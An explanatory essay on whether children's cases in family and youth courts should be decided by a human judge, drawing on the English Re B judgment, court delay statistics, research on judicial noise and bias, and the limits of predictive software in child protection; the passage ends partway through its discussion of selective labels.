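# Should Children's Cases Be Decided by a Human Judge? AI in Family and Youth Courts

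## What courts decide about children and where AI enters

Family courts and youth courts decide where children live, how often they see each parent, whether the state may remove them from home, and what happens when they commit a crime. Almost everywhere, human judges make these decisions, as do lay magistrates or panels in some countries. AI systems can now summarise evidence, draft judgments and propose outcomes, which raises the question of whether the people in these cases, above all the child, have a right to have a human decide.

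*Re B* (Hesford, 2026), an English judgment from May 2026, concerns a girl, B, who was eight months old when her parents brought her to hospital with a complex skull fracture, bleeding inside the skull and bruises. The local authority, the council responsible for protecting children in its area, planned to have her adopted, with no direct contact with her parents afterwards. Both parents denied causing the injuries and asked for her back. Judge Hesford had a file of more than 2,600 pages and a five-day hearing. The medical experts agreed that the fracture took considerable force, but they could not exclude an unusual accident, such as a fall from the father's arms. The judge called the parents' own testimony crucial alongside the medical evidence, and she found it extremely useful to have watched them give it.

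The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice to the public, reproduces the judge's main findings. She found that one of the parents had caused the injuries through handling that fell below reasonable care, but she could not tell which parent or how it happened. She was satisfied that neither had done it deliberately. On that basis, the case could go on to a second stage, about B's future.

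Suppose software had read the same file and a transcript of the same testimony, and had reached the same findings just as reliably. Would that have wronged B or her parents? Those who answer yes believe in some form of right to a human judge, while those who answer no think the state owes B a careful and correct decision, whatever its source.

### The kinds of case

In England and Wales, the most common children's case is a dispute between separated parents over where the child lives, how much time the child spends with the other parent, which school to choose, or whether one parent may move abroad with the child. The judge first has to find facts, and the hardest of these usually concern abuse that one parent alleges and the other denies, often with no witness except the child. The judge then predicts how the child will fare under each proposed arrangement and whether the parents will keep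 to it. Finally, the judge weighs things that have no common measure, such as a settled home against a close bond with the parent who has moved away. The Children Act 1989, the main statute for England and Wales, gives the judge an unranked and unweighted checklist of seven matters to consider, including the child's wishes and feelings, the child's needs, any harm or risk of harm, and how capable each parent is.

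Care proceedings are cases in which the state asks a court to supervise a child or remove the child from the parents. English judges decide them in two steps. At the threshold step, the judge must find that the child is suffering significant harm, or is likely to, and (in most cases) that the cause is care below what one could reasonably expect of a parent. The judge decides whether disputed events more probably happened than not. This step already involves prediction, since likely future harm is enough. At the welfare step, the judge chooses between a return home, a placement with relatives, foster care and adoption. Adoption ends the legal tie between the child and the birth parents, and courts almost never undo it, so the judge has to predict how the child will fare throughout childhood and beyond. B's case had passed only the threshold step when the judge gave her ruling.

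In a youth crime case, the court must be sure that the young person committed the offence, a much higher standard of proof than in a care case. It then predicts whether the young person will offend again and how each possible sentence would affect that risk. It weighs the young person's welfare and prospects against the gravity of the offence, the harm to the victim and the safety of others. English courts must have regard to the young person's welfare, but the principal aim of the youth justice system, by statute, is to prevent offending. The minimum age for standing trial is 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany.

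Health cases reach a judge when doctors and parents disagree about treatment, or when a teenager refuses it. The judge has to establish the diagnosis and outlook, predict what the treatment would achieve and how much distress it would cause, and weigh a longer life against its burdens. In an asylum claim, the tribunal may first have to decide whether the applicant's account of past events is true and how old the applicant is, since many young people arrive without papers. It then predicts the danger of returning to a country the judge has probably never seen. If the claim fails, the judge may still have to weigh the child's interests against the state's interest in immigration control.

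### Best interests and the right to be heard

The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child underlies most of this national law. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. Three of its articles directly concern who decides children's cases and how.

Under the best interests standard in Article 3, the child's best interests must be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, including those of courts. Many family courts go further and treat the child's welfare as paramount, which means it decides the case, while Article 3 allows other considerations to carry weight too. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained in its General Comment No. 14 (2013) that the article gives children a right to have their best interests assessed, guides the interpretation of ambiguous laws, and sets a procedural rule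 that decision-makers must explain how they took the child's interests into account. Because the standard applies to one particular child, a judge cannot simply apply what is good for children on average.

Article 12 gives children the right to be heard. A child who is capable of forming views may express them freely in all matters affecting the child, and the decision-maker must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. There is no minimum age. A judge may still order the opposite of what the child wants. In court proceedings, the child can speak directly or through a representative or another suitable body. B, who was two, had a children's guardian, an independent professional who speaks for the child in care proceedings. The guardian supported the council's plan.

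Article 40 gives further guarantees to children accused of crimes. They are entitled to a decision without delay, in a fair hearing, by a "competent, independent and impartial authority or judicial body", with legal or other suitable help. If convicted, they can have a higher authority or court review the case. Their treatment must foster their sense of dignity and worth and take their age into account.

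None of the three articles explicitly requires a human decision-maker, because nobody had a reason to write such a requirement in 1989. A supporter of the right can argue that the articles imply it, since only a person can hear a child and be impartial. A sceptic can reply that "authority or judicial body" describes a function, and that anything that performs it well enough satisfies the text. Both readings are possible, and the choice between them depends on what hearings and judges are for.

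### Five levels of AI involvement

"AI in court" covers anything from a typing aid to a machine that gives the ruling. Five levels help to keep these apart:

1. Clerical help and translation: software transcribes, anonymises, translates or rewords what people have said or written.
2. Research and summary: software finds legal sources or condenses the evidence, and the judge works from the result.
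3. A draft or recommendation: software proposes an outcome or writes part of the judgment, which has no effect until a judge adopts it.
4. A decision open to human appeal: the software's ruling takes effect unless a party takes it to a human judge.
5. A final decision: the software's ruling stands, with no human above it.

Clerical tools are already ordinary in some courts. In Germany, Jano, a tool that removes personal details from judgments before publication, went into regular use in civil courts in December 2025, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. In children's cases, Cafcass, the public body that advises English family courts about children's welfare, uses a program called Scribe to draft personal letters to children. In an example from GovNet's *AI for Good*, a formal paragraph about the court process becomes a "special robot mission" for a child who loves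 robots. Staff must review every letter before it goes out.

After writing her judgment, Judge Hesford used the judiciary's secure version of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to produce two simpler versions for B's parents. The mother had the reading comprehension of an eleven-year-old, and the father that of a child of about eight. All the advocates called the results immensely useful. But rewording can subtly change the meaning. The bullet-point version, as the Transparency Project reproduces it, lists deliberate injury among the things the judge "did not find". The judge did write that, but she also wrote that she was satisfied nobody had inflicted the injuries deliberately. The difference matters to a parent under suspicion, because a court can fail to find deliberate injury without ruling it out.

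Judges in England and Wales can use the same Copilot system for research and summaries. The Chancellor of the High Court, Sir Colin Birss, gives it his finished judgments and asks it to look for internal inconsistencies. He is also the lead judge for AI, and according to *Talking Family Law*, a podcast by the family lawyers' association Resolution, a senior judge covers family justice under him. A summary of evidence can affect a case more than a consistency check on a finished judgment. When there are 2,600 pages of evidence, a person or a system has to select what to include. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*, an Australian consultation paper with sources up to 2024, warns that a summary may omit relevant facts or stress immaterial ones, and so indirectly shape the decision.

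The best-documented drafting tool is OLGA, which the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart uses for appeals by car buyers who sued manufacturers over software that cut diesel emissions only during official tests. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how it works. OLGA searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply for facts the judges have specified in advance, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. It also sorts the appeals into groups the judges have defined. Where a case fits a standard decision, OLGA fills the court's template with the price, the mileage and other details. The judge decides the case and can click on each item to see its source in the file. Of more than 28,000 appeals originally filed, fewer than 5,000 remained in autumn 2025.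 Spoenle partly credits the software, though the flow of new diesel claims in the lower courts also dried up that year.

Frauke, a similar German project, is for air passengers' claims over delayed and cancelled flights, where judgments consist largely of standard passages. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a national system in Chinese courts that goes further, finding comparable cases and drafting judgments from them. In the United States, some criminal courts use COMPAS, which produces a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based on past records. The judge receives the score as advice on the sentence.

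None of these systems was built to decide where a child should live. The German ones depend on having thousands of near-identical files and a formula for the answer, which such cases lack. The project list in the Presidents of the German Higher Regional Courts' *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026) has headings for anonymisation, speech recognition, translation, file sorting and mass claims, but none for family or youth cases, though a family judge may also use the general tools. The most similar tools in family law give suggestions to the couple rather than to a judge. Amica, an Australian service, proposes how separating couples could divide their property, based on their circumstances, other couples' agreements and how courts usually handle such disputes.

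Fewer courts than headlines suggest let software make rulings that a human can overturn. Estonia is the usual example, because of reports in 2019 that it planned to have AI decide small claims. Its justice ministry later said that it did not want to replace human judges and was automating procedural steps. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal guides parties through an online questionnaire and an automated negotiation tool, but a human member decides whatever they cannot settle. China comes closest, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that Chinese courts automate judgments in some cases. Ferrari and colleagues also mention regional "robojudges" there, but the label is broad and does not prove that no judge signs the judgments.

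The Victorian paper describes no court where AI makes a final ruling with no human above it, and it has no example of a machine deciding a case about a child. Its closest example is a private system, eBay's AI-assisted process, which resolved 60 million disputes between buyers and sellers in 2011. Lisa Harker, who directs the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body for the family courts, spoke more recently about England and Wales in *Improving children's lives*, a lecture to family judges and lawyers (Harker, 2026). She said that nobody was proposing to replace family judges with a machine, and that family law seemed among the areas least likely to benefit from it. She also reported that the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, had argued that AI could replace judges in certain cases, giving the assessment of personal injury damages as an example.

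### What family courts used by late 2026

AI had by then entered English family courts mostly through documents. Harker said that court papers frequently contain AI-generated text, because social workers use transcription tools, lawyers search for case law with AI, and parents without lawyers ask ChatGPT to write their submissions. In four out of five disputes between parents, at least one side has no lawyer.

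The Observatory's 2026 briefing covers families' experience, administration and decision support. Social Work Today's *Could AI improve the experiences for those in the family justice system?* (2026) summarises its findings. A question-and-answer assistant for families on the Cafcass website handled around 2,500 queries a month in late 2024 and passes questions it cannot answer to a human adviser. Some courts have begun to use AI transcription in civil and family hearings. For decision support, the briefing describes negotiation platforms and predictive models, including risk scores for child protection, but the evidence that they work is limited. The briefing calls for "human-led" uses.

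In September 2026 the Transparency Project reported on a briefing by JUSTICE, a law reform charity, under a headline warning that social workers' use of AI may lead to injustice in family proceedings. The briefing warns that transcription software can make mistakes with accents, tone and unusual speech. Such mistakes matter because a social worker's note of what a frightened child said may be the most important page in the file.

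Judges have begun to see material prepared with AI. *AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer who writes as julia507, describes two cases besides B's. In *D (a child) (recusal)*, a mother without a lawyer relied on legal argument generated by AI. The Court of Appeal found this entirely understandable, but held that every party, with or without a lawyer, must make sure that the cases they cite are genuine. In *M v F*, a witness had used AI to prepare a statement, and even after long questioning the judge could not establish how. Her account of *M v F* relies on other people's reports, so the details are less certain than those of the Court of Appeal's ruling.

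The effect on families is unknown. In July 2026, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) counted 45 AI and data tools in use or in development across civil justice in England and Wales. The full review behind that count, Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence and justice*, found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. Evaluators asked staff whether the tools saved them time.

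A family judge in 2026 may write every word of a judgment and still depend on AI, because AI helped make the record the judge reads. A right to a human judge would not, by itself, remove that dependence.

### What it means to hold a right

A right to a human judge is a claim. In the standard analysis, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave in 1913, a person has a claim that something be done when someone else owes them a duty to do it. Asserting a right to a human judge therefore means saying who holds the claim, who owes the duty, and what the duty requires.

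The right would belong to the people whose lives the court is deciding, such as the child, each parent or the young defendant. The council in B's case was also a party, but it is hard to see how a machine's ruling could wrong a council. Several people in one case can hold the right and disagree about whether to use it. For example, a father may be content with a quick ruling from software while the mother insists on a human judge.

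The duty falls on the state and on the individual judge. The state would have to appoint enough judges and leave the decision to them, and the judge would have to make the decision rather than just sign it. Private people do not have this duty, so two parents who settle their finances on a program's suggestion have violated nobody's right.

The duty requires a human to reach the decision. AI transcripts and translations don't affect this, while a final ruling by software plainly breaches the duty. Draft orders are harder to assess. A judge who adopts a draft after checking it against the evidence has made the decision, unlike one who adopts it unread, but the order looks the same in both cases. An appeal to a human may also come late, since a child who moves house under an automated ruling may live there for months before the appeal is heard.

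A right is also harder to set aside than a good reason. Courts have good reasons to provide comfortable waiting rooms, but they do without them when money is short. A right is supposed to hold up against ordinary cost-cutting, though perhaps not against every emergency. A court can also violate a right and still reach the correct outcome, which is why the imaginary machine in B's case had to be as accurate as the judge.

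Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to a particular person. On the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, the right-holder is the person who controls the duty and can enforce or waive it. Small children can't exercise that control, and Neil MacCormick argued in 1976 that a theory on which babies have no rights must be wrong. Hart's defenders can answer that a representative exercises the control for the child. On the interest theory, which Joseph Raz developed, a person has a right when some interest of theirs is a sufficient reason to put others under a duty. That account fits a two-year-old more easily, but supporters of a human judge still have to name an interest of the child that a human judge serves and an equally accurate machine would not.

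Waiver means giving up a right by consent. Many legal rights can be waived. For example, an American defendant can usually give up trial by jury. Some rights cannot be waived, such as the right not to be enslaved. When several people hold the same right, one person's waiver releases others only from their duty to that person, so B's father could not have given up her claim by giving up his own. B was too young to consent, and the court was judging the care she received from the two people who would normally consent for her.

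## Delay and inconsistency among human judges

At least sixteen months passed between B's arrival in hospital and Judge Hesford's ruling on her injuries. That is about two-thirds of the life of a child who has just turned two. When he ruled, the court had still not decided where B would grow up.

The case against requiring a human judge begins with delay and inconsistency. Children wait because there are only so many judges, and two children with similar cases can get different outcomes because judges differ. If software could decide sooner and more consistently, and no less accurately, then children would bear the harms of a right to a human judge that most of them never asked for.

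### How long children wait

Since 2014, care proceedings in England and Wales have had a legal limit of 26 weeks, which a judge may extend by up to eight weeks at a time where this is necessary to resolve the case justly. Most cases take longer than 26 weeks. In April to June 2026, the latest quarter with official figures, the average care case took 37 weeks and courts finished 36% of cases within the limit, according to Solicitors Journal's *Rise in family court cases*. The average was a week shorter than a year earlier, but the share finished within the limit was unchanged. The Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives an average of 38 weeks for 2025, three fewer than in 2024. At the end of 2025, 159 of about 10,000 open public law cases (mostly care cases) had been running for 90 weeks or more.

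The 26-week limit does not apply to disputes between parents. These took 33 weeks on average in the same quarter of 2026, and courts finished 52% of them within 26 weeks. The average was three weeks shorter than a year before, but it may understate delays because it covers only cases that have ended. In 2025 parents started 55,311 such cases and courts disposed of 43,925. If the two counts are comparable, the backlog grew while the average fell. *Family court* (2026), the Ministry of Justice's running count of cases, lists 14,833 new cases in the second quarter of 2026.

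How long a child's case takes varies widely by area. *Improving family court services for children* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, compares areas in December 2024. Care-type cases took an average of 24 weeks in Wales and 53 in London, while disputes between parents took an average of 18 weeks in Wales and 70 in London.

Northern Ireland's published counts show how many cases are waiting better than how long they wait. According to the Northern Ireland Courts and Tribunals Service's *NICTS quarterly provisional figures April to June 2026* (2026), magistrates' courts received 768 civil and family applications in that quarter and disposed of 720. But they kept pace with youth crime, receiving 280 young defendants and dealing with 284. The United States has a different kind of time limit. Under a 1997 federal law, a state must generally ask a court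 to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, with exceptions such as when relatives are looking after the child.

### Why months matter more to a small child

The Children Act 1989 requires judges to assume, as a general principle, that delay is likely to harm the child's welfare. Part of the reason is that the same delay takes up a larger share of a younger child's life. Thirty-seven weeks is the entire life so far of a baby whom the council removed at birth 37 weeks ago, but about 6% of a twelve-year-old's.

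Attachment is the larger reason that delay harms children. Children usually form their first strong bonds with particular carers between about six months and two years of age, so a baby who spends those months with a foster carer will probably bond with the foster carer. The court may be choosing between the parents, a grandmother and an adoptive family, but delay makes all of these options worse, because each now means separating the child from the person she relies on most. Some English councils try to avoid this by placing babies with foster carers who are approved to adopt them if the court agrees.

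The best experimental evidence on timing comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in Romania, where researchers randomly assigned 136 young children living in institutions to either foster families or the usual care. The fostered children later did better on intelligence tests, and those who moved before the age of two tended to gain most. This is good evidence that lost early months are hard to make up. It is weaker evidence about the harm from another eleven weeks in an English court, because children in care proceedings usually wait in a family home rather than an orphanage.

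Research on English adoptions is more relevant but harder to interpret. Julie Selwyn and colleagues found in 2014 that adoptions broke down more often when the child was older at placement. But children placed late have often also lived longer with abuse or neglect, so court delay can explain only part of the difference.

Delay can also harm older children when the dispute is between their parents. In *A family damaged by court proceedings?*, Doughty (2026) describes a twelve-year-old boy, whom she calls Jon, whose parents had been in court for more than three years. No safeguarding risks justified ending his relationship with his father. The court ordered supervised contact, and Jon sat through more than 30 sessions facing the other way and refusing to speak. His guardian told the judge that the family justice system had failed him. The judge thought that attempts to resolve the conflict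 had fuelled it. A ruling in the first few months might have come before Jon's position hardened, although nobody can know whether it would have worked.

### How much of the delay a machine could remove

Deciding takes up a small part of a typical case. B's hearing lasted five days. Before a hearing like hers, doctors have to report on the injuries, social workers have to assess the parents and any relatives who offer to take the child, and the council has to find somewhere for the child to live. Software that could rule in a minute would still need the report on the skull fracture. Some waiting is also useful. A mother who has stopped drinking needs months to show that she can stay sober, and a court that ruled in week ten would have to guess whether she could.

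The regional figures support this reply. Wales has human judges and the same 26-week limit, and its average care case finished within that limit. London's cases may well be harder, but both places use human judges, so the 29-week gap between them suggests that much of the delay has another cause.

The figures don't clearly show whether a lack of lawyers, a popular explanation for delay, makes cases take longer. *Slight improvement in public family law resolution*, in the New Law Journal, reports that neither parent had legal support in 49% of private family cases in the first quarter of 2026. A judge who has to explain the procedure to both parents presumably needs more time. Yet the Ministry of Justice reports that cases took longer when both sides had lawyers, or when only the respondent did. People probably hire lawyers for the cases that are hardest to settle. If so, the figures can't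 show whether more legal aid would shorten cases or lengthen them.

Judge time still matters, because families wait for a free courtroom and then for a written judgment, and more decision-makers would shorten both waits. The Master of the Rolls uses the example of personal injury damages, which Harker says an AI system could assess in a couple of minutes, compared with a wait of perhaps two years for a judge. But assessing damages means putting a number on an injury, and a judge in a care case has to establish much more before making a decision.

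Most of the recorded time savings come from sorting and typing. Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly on the independence of judges, describes VICTOR, a system that helps Brazil's Supreme Court check whether appeals are admissible. A person needs 44 minutes on average for a check that takes VICTOR a few seconds. She also describes a Nigerian project that scans paper case files and drafts legal opinions so prosecutors can consider pretrial release within days of an arrest instead of months. She warns that software can also add delay if it miscategorizes a case at the start.

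A right to a human judge permits all of these uses, since a person still makes the decision. Delay is therefore an argument against the right only to the extent that the judge's own work causes it. Based on the English figures, judges' work causes some of the delay, but how much is unknown. In Wales it seems to cause little.

### Noise and bias

Inconsistency is a more direct objection, because it concerns the decision itself. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the standard way of describing it in their book *Noise* (2021). Suppose that each case has a correct answer, and call the difference between the judge's answer and the correct one the error. Bias is the average error, which shows whether decisions lean in one direction. Noise is the unwanted variation between decisions in cases that are alike, and its measure is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly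 how far they typically lie from their own average. Squaring every error and taking the average gives the mean squared error, and this splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The formula has no third term because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Reducing noise therefore lowers error even if the decisions are right on average, and when noise and bias are equal in size, the same reduction in either lowers error by the same amount.

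An invented example shows how noise can go unnoticed. Four young people have committed offences, and the correct periods of probation are 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. The table shows how many months of probation two judges and a piece of software would each impose.

| Case (invented) | Correct | Judge A | Judge B | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Third | 8 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
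| Fourth | 10 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Both judges impose seven months on average, which is also the correct average, so comparing only their averages would reveal no problem. But the first young person gets seven months from Judge A and one month from Judge B. Each judge is off by three months in every case, sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient, so each has a bias of 0, noise of 3 and a mean squared error of 0² + 3² = 9. The software always imposes two months too many, so it has a bias of 2, noise of 0 and a mean squared error of 2² + 0² = 4. By this measure the software is better than either judge, even though it is too harsh on everybody. If it imposed four months too many each time, its mean squared error would be 16, which is worse than the judges'.

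Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish three sources of noise. Some judges are harsher than others in general. Some react differently to particular kinds of case, as judges A and B do. And one judge may decide the same case differently on different days, for reasons unrelated to the case.

The formula suits decisions about the length of a sentence, where three months too long is about as bad as three months too short. It suits care proceedings less well because the errors there are of different kinds. Sending a baby back to a parent who then injures her and placing for adoption a baby who would have been safe at home are both terrible mistakes, and a single squared number doesn't show which of them a court tends to make. The correct answer is also usually unknown, which makes bias harder to measure than noise. To measure noise, researchers can give several judges the same file and compare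 their answers without knowing which is right.

### Football results and juvenile sentences

Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, looked for arbitrary day-to-day variation in sentencing in Louisiana's juvenile courts. They studied 9,234 young people aged 10 to 17, each with a first conviction for a single offence, whom 209 judges sentenced during the football seasons from 1996 to 2012. Louisiana had no sentencing guidelines for these cases, so in most of them judges could choose any period up to the offender's twenty-first birthday. The average sentence, whether on probation or in custody, was 514 days.

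The two economists compared these sentences with the results of Louisiana State University's football team, which has an enormous following in the state. An expected defeat should not upset fans much, so they used betting odds to identify surprise results. Bookmakers favoured the team by four points or more in 122 Saturday games, and it lost 14 of them. In the working week after one of these losses, judges imposed sentences about 32 days longer, or 6% of the average sentence. The young people could not have caused the difference, because prosecutors had typically brought their cases about two months before. Surprise wins had no clear effect, and neither did the results of other prominent teams or the university's own games in the following week.

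Judges gave longer sentences after an upset loss but were no more likely to choose custody over probation. The increase was larger among judges who had taken their first degree at the university, and it fell mostly on black defendants. The ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* summarises an earlier working paper, which put the increase at 74 days for judges who had studied there.

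This finding rests on only fourteen football games, and the published estimate has a margin of error that runs from about 6 to 58 days. In the simplest version of the analysis, which does not adjust for the offence or the judge, the effect is 34 days and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result reportedly holds under several other ways of calculating the uncertainty, which helps. The figures for particular groups of judges and defendants deserve less weight because each uses only part of the data from those fourteen weeks.

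The best-known study of this type, by Shai Danziger and colleagues in 2011, found that Israeli parole judges became less likely to grant requests as a session went on, and much more likely to do so after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often anyway, tended to come up just before a break. Danziger's team defended the result, but few people should now rely on it alone. The objection applies less to Eren and Mocan's study, because court schedules are unrelated to whether a favoured team loses.

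Even if the football effect is taken at face value, it explains only a little of the variation in sentences. For disturbing the peace, sentences in Louisiana averaged 313 days, with a standard deviation of 232. Two young people with the same recorded offence could easily receive sentences a year apart, even in a week without a game.

### Variation from judge to judge

Some of the 232-day spread reflects differences between cases. "Disturbing the peace" can cover a shouting match or a night that frightens a whole street, and a good judge should treat them differently. Outcomes in care cases should also vary, because judges apply the best interests standard to each child individually. Different outcomes are therefore weak evidence of inconsistency until researchers can rule out differences between the cases.

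When a computer assigns cases at random, every judge gets roughly the same mix over the years, so if one judge locks up many more young people than another, the difference comes from the judges. Anna Aizer and Joseph Doyle used this in *Juvenile Incarceration, Human Capital, and Future Crime* (2015). They followed more than 35,000 young offenders in a large American county over ten years and compared those who happened to get a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. Young people who were locked up because they got a strict judge were substantially less likely to finish high school and more likely to go to prison as adults, including for violent crimes.

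The size and nature of the later harm are less certain than the variation among judges. Eren and Mocan later applied the same method to Louisiana and found no effect of juvenile custody on later violent crime. Research on race is also mixed. An earlier Louisiana study by Eren, Mocan and Briggs Depew found that young people received harsher punishment from judges of their own race, while a study of Arab and Jewish judges in Israel found that judges favoured their own group.

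For care cases, the comparable evidence mostly concerns the officials who investigate families before a judge sees them. In a 2007 study in Illinois, Doyle found that children in borderline cases did better if the investigator they happened to get left them at home. Max Gross and Jason Baron used a similar method in Michigan and found in 2022 that foster care reduced later maltreatment and improved school attendance. Both studies show that the investigator a family happens to get can change a child's life. Their results differ on whether the stricter or the more lenient investigators are making the mistake, perhaps because foster care is better in one state than in the other.

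Much of this variation is arguably legitimate, because the law often leaves a range of acceptable answers. One judge may care more about a settled home and another about a close bond with an absent parent, and the Children Act does not rank the two. But the child's future then depends on which judge the court's listing office happened to assign. Software would remove that element of chance by applying the same values to every case, although whoever designed or trained it would choose those values.

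The main danger of consistency is that a single error affects every case. If sentencing software added two months to every sentence, it would do so to every young person in the country, whereas a harsh judge affects only one courtroom. Disagreement between judges can also alert lawyers and appeal courts that something may be wrong. But a steady error is easy to correct once someone finds it, by taking two months off each sentence, while nobody can correct a judge's bad week that way. Aziz Huq, an American law professor, thinks the case for machines is strong enough that he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. Experiments are needed to find out how far current systems would reduce error in children's cases. The courts' own records won't settle it, because nobody sees how a child would have fared under a different order.

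Courts can also reduce noise without machines. Guidelines narrow the range of sentences, and panels average out differences between judges. If two judges' errors are independent, averaging their decisions halves the noise² term. Judges A and B would get every case exactly right together, but only because the example gives them opposite errors. Real colleagues share many of their errors. Some English family cases already go before two or three lay magistrates. Extending this to full-time judges would make decisions more consistent, but it would take the second judge away from another child's hearing and lengthen the queue.

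## Can AI judge a child's best interests?

A faster and more consistent decision-maker helps children only if it gets their cases right at least as often as a judge does. Some questions have a factual answer, such as whether somebody hurt B on purpose, even if no court can prove it. But the court also had to decide where B should grow up, and no past event settles that. We need to say what would make a home right for her before asking whether software could find it.

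### Probabilities and values

The American law professor Robert Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*, argued that the best interests standard is often indeterminate, meaning that the law and the facts together do not single out one answer. He treated the judge's task as a problem of rational choice. For each possible home, the judge lists the ways the child's life might go, estimates how likely each one is, and decides how good each would be for the child. The best home is the one with the highest expected value:

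expected value of a home = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Mnookin thought that judges usually lack both the predictions and the agreed values they need to decide what is best for a child. Psychologists cannot confidently predict how a particular child will fare over many years in one home rather than another. Even if predictions were perfect, people would still disagree about what a good childhood is, for example whether security matters more than intellectual stimulation.

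An invented case shows how the two gaps differ. A nine-year-old girl who lives with her mother would have an 80% chance of feeling secure and a 50% chance of doing well at school. With her father, those chances would be 60% and 80%. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a judge gives to security, and 1 − w the weight given to school.

mother: 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3w

father: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

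The two homes score equally when w is 0.6. A judge who gives security more weight than that should choose the mother, and one who gives it less should choose the father, although both know the same things about the girl. Now suppose the school estimate for the father was too optimistic, and the true chance is 60%. The tipping point drops to one third, so a judge who gave security a weight of 0.5 chose the father when that judge's own values favored the mother.

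Better data could correct the second mistake, and software may well estimate probabilities better than people do. But no amount of data can determine the value of w. If software decides the case, w comes from a legislature, a developer, or the software's training.

A legislature could in principle fix the weights, but few have tried. The American Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act requires courts to consider "all relevant factors" and names several. *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, an article about that provision, describes such discretion as the law's usual solution when rules that guide judges accurately are too hard to write. Almost forty years after his original article, Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, stood by both of his arguments. He thought the lists of factors that many American states had since adopted did little to guide judges, because they included nearly everything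 that might matter. He also worried that so open a standard encourages judges to go by gut feeling. Supporters of software can therefore reasonably reply that a program with a written value for w would at least let the public see the value and argue about it. The reply works less well for a large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents, because nobody can look up its w.

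Mnookin thought that some cases had a clear answer. If only one of two homes exposes the child to serious harm in the near future, a judge can choose between them without predicting the child's whole life. But he counted a case as easy only if exactly one of the people asking for the child knows her well and poses no danger to her. Many care cases fail that test, because the alternative to a poor home is often a foster family the child has never met. He also distinguished disputes between parents from child protection, where the state enforces minimum standards on families. He feared that a vague standard in child protection would let officials remove children too readily. The threshold step in English care cases partly meets this concern.

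### Drawing lots

If nobody can tell which of two decent homes is better, a long inquiry may waste the child's time. The philosopher Jon Elster (1987), in *Solomonic Judgments*, took this as a reason to consider drawing lots, which is quick and gives both parents the same chance. He argued in part that the search for the child's best interests can damage them, since the parents spend months collecting evidence against each other while the child lives between them. The law professor Martin Guggenheim (1994), in *The Best Interests of the Child*, likewise held that using the best-interests standard often produces bad results for the particular child.

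A machine can decide custody faster than a judge, but speed alone doesn't justify using one, because a coin toss is at least as fast. Supporters therefore have to show that the machine picks the better home more often than chance does, and in a truly indeterminate case neither home is better. The machine might even do harm that a coin would not, because the losing parent may take the result as a measurement showing that the other parent is better.

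Drawing lots also has serious drawbacks. A parent who has barely looked after the child could get an even chance of custody just by applying, and could use that threat to extract money from the other parent. Mnookin also considered the coin toss, and objected that the state would appear to give up its responsibility for the child. In practice, courts disapprove of it. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) notes that the Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull after he tossed a coin in a custody case. His removal also rested on other misconduct.

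*Divorce Child Custody Disputes (1987)* looks for a middle way in standards that settle disputes automatically without being arbitrary. A common proposal of this kind is that the child stays with whichever parent has done most of the daily care. Someone would still have to find out which parent that was, but the answer would then follow directly, and a court would hardly need AI to reach it.

### The outcomes nobody observes

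Where one home really is better or safer than another, software might learn to recognise it from past cases. Software learns by finding patterns that go with each case's label, which is the outcome attached to it, such as "seriously harmed within a year". But some past cases have no label, because in child protection the officials' own decisions determine which cases get one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

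Suppose a council receives 1,000 referrals about children who may be at risk, and courts remove 200 of those children from their homes. These numbers are invented.

| | Children | Seriously harmed at home within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home | 800 | 40 |
| Removed | 200 | Unknown: anything from 0 to 200 |
| All referrals | 1,000 | Anything from 40 to 240 |

Of the children who stayed at home, 5% came to serious harm. Nobody knows what would have happened to the removed children if they had stayed, so the risk across all 1,000 referrals could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

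The gap matters more because courts don't remove children at random and often act on information that never enters the database. Suppose 100 of these families have the same computer record, showing a parent who uses drugs and a child with an earlier injury. Courts remove 60 of the children and leave the other 40 at home, in most cases because a social worker has met a sober grandmother who lives in the house. Two of those 40 are later harmed, so software trained on these outcomes would estimate a 5% risk for this kind of record. If 30 of the 60 removed children would have been harmed at home, the true risk for the whole group is 32%. Leaving all 100 at home on the software's recommendation would expose 30 more children to serious harm.

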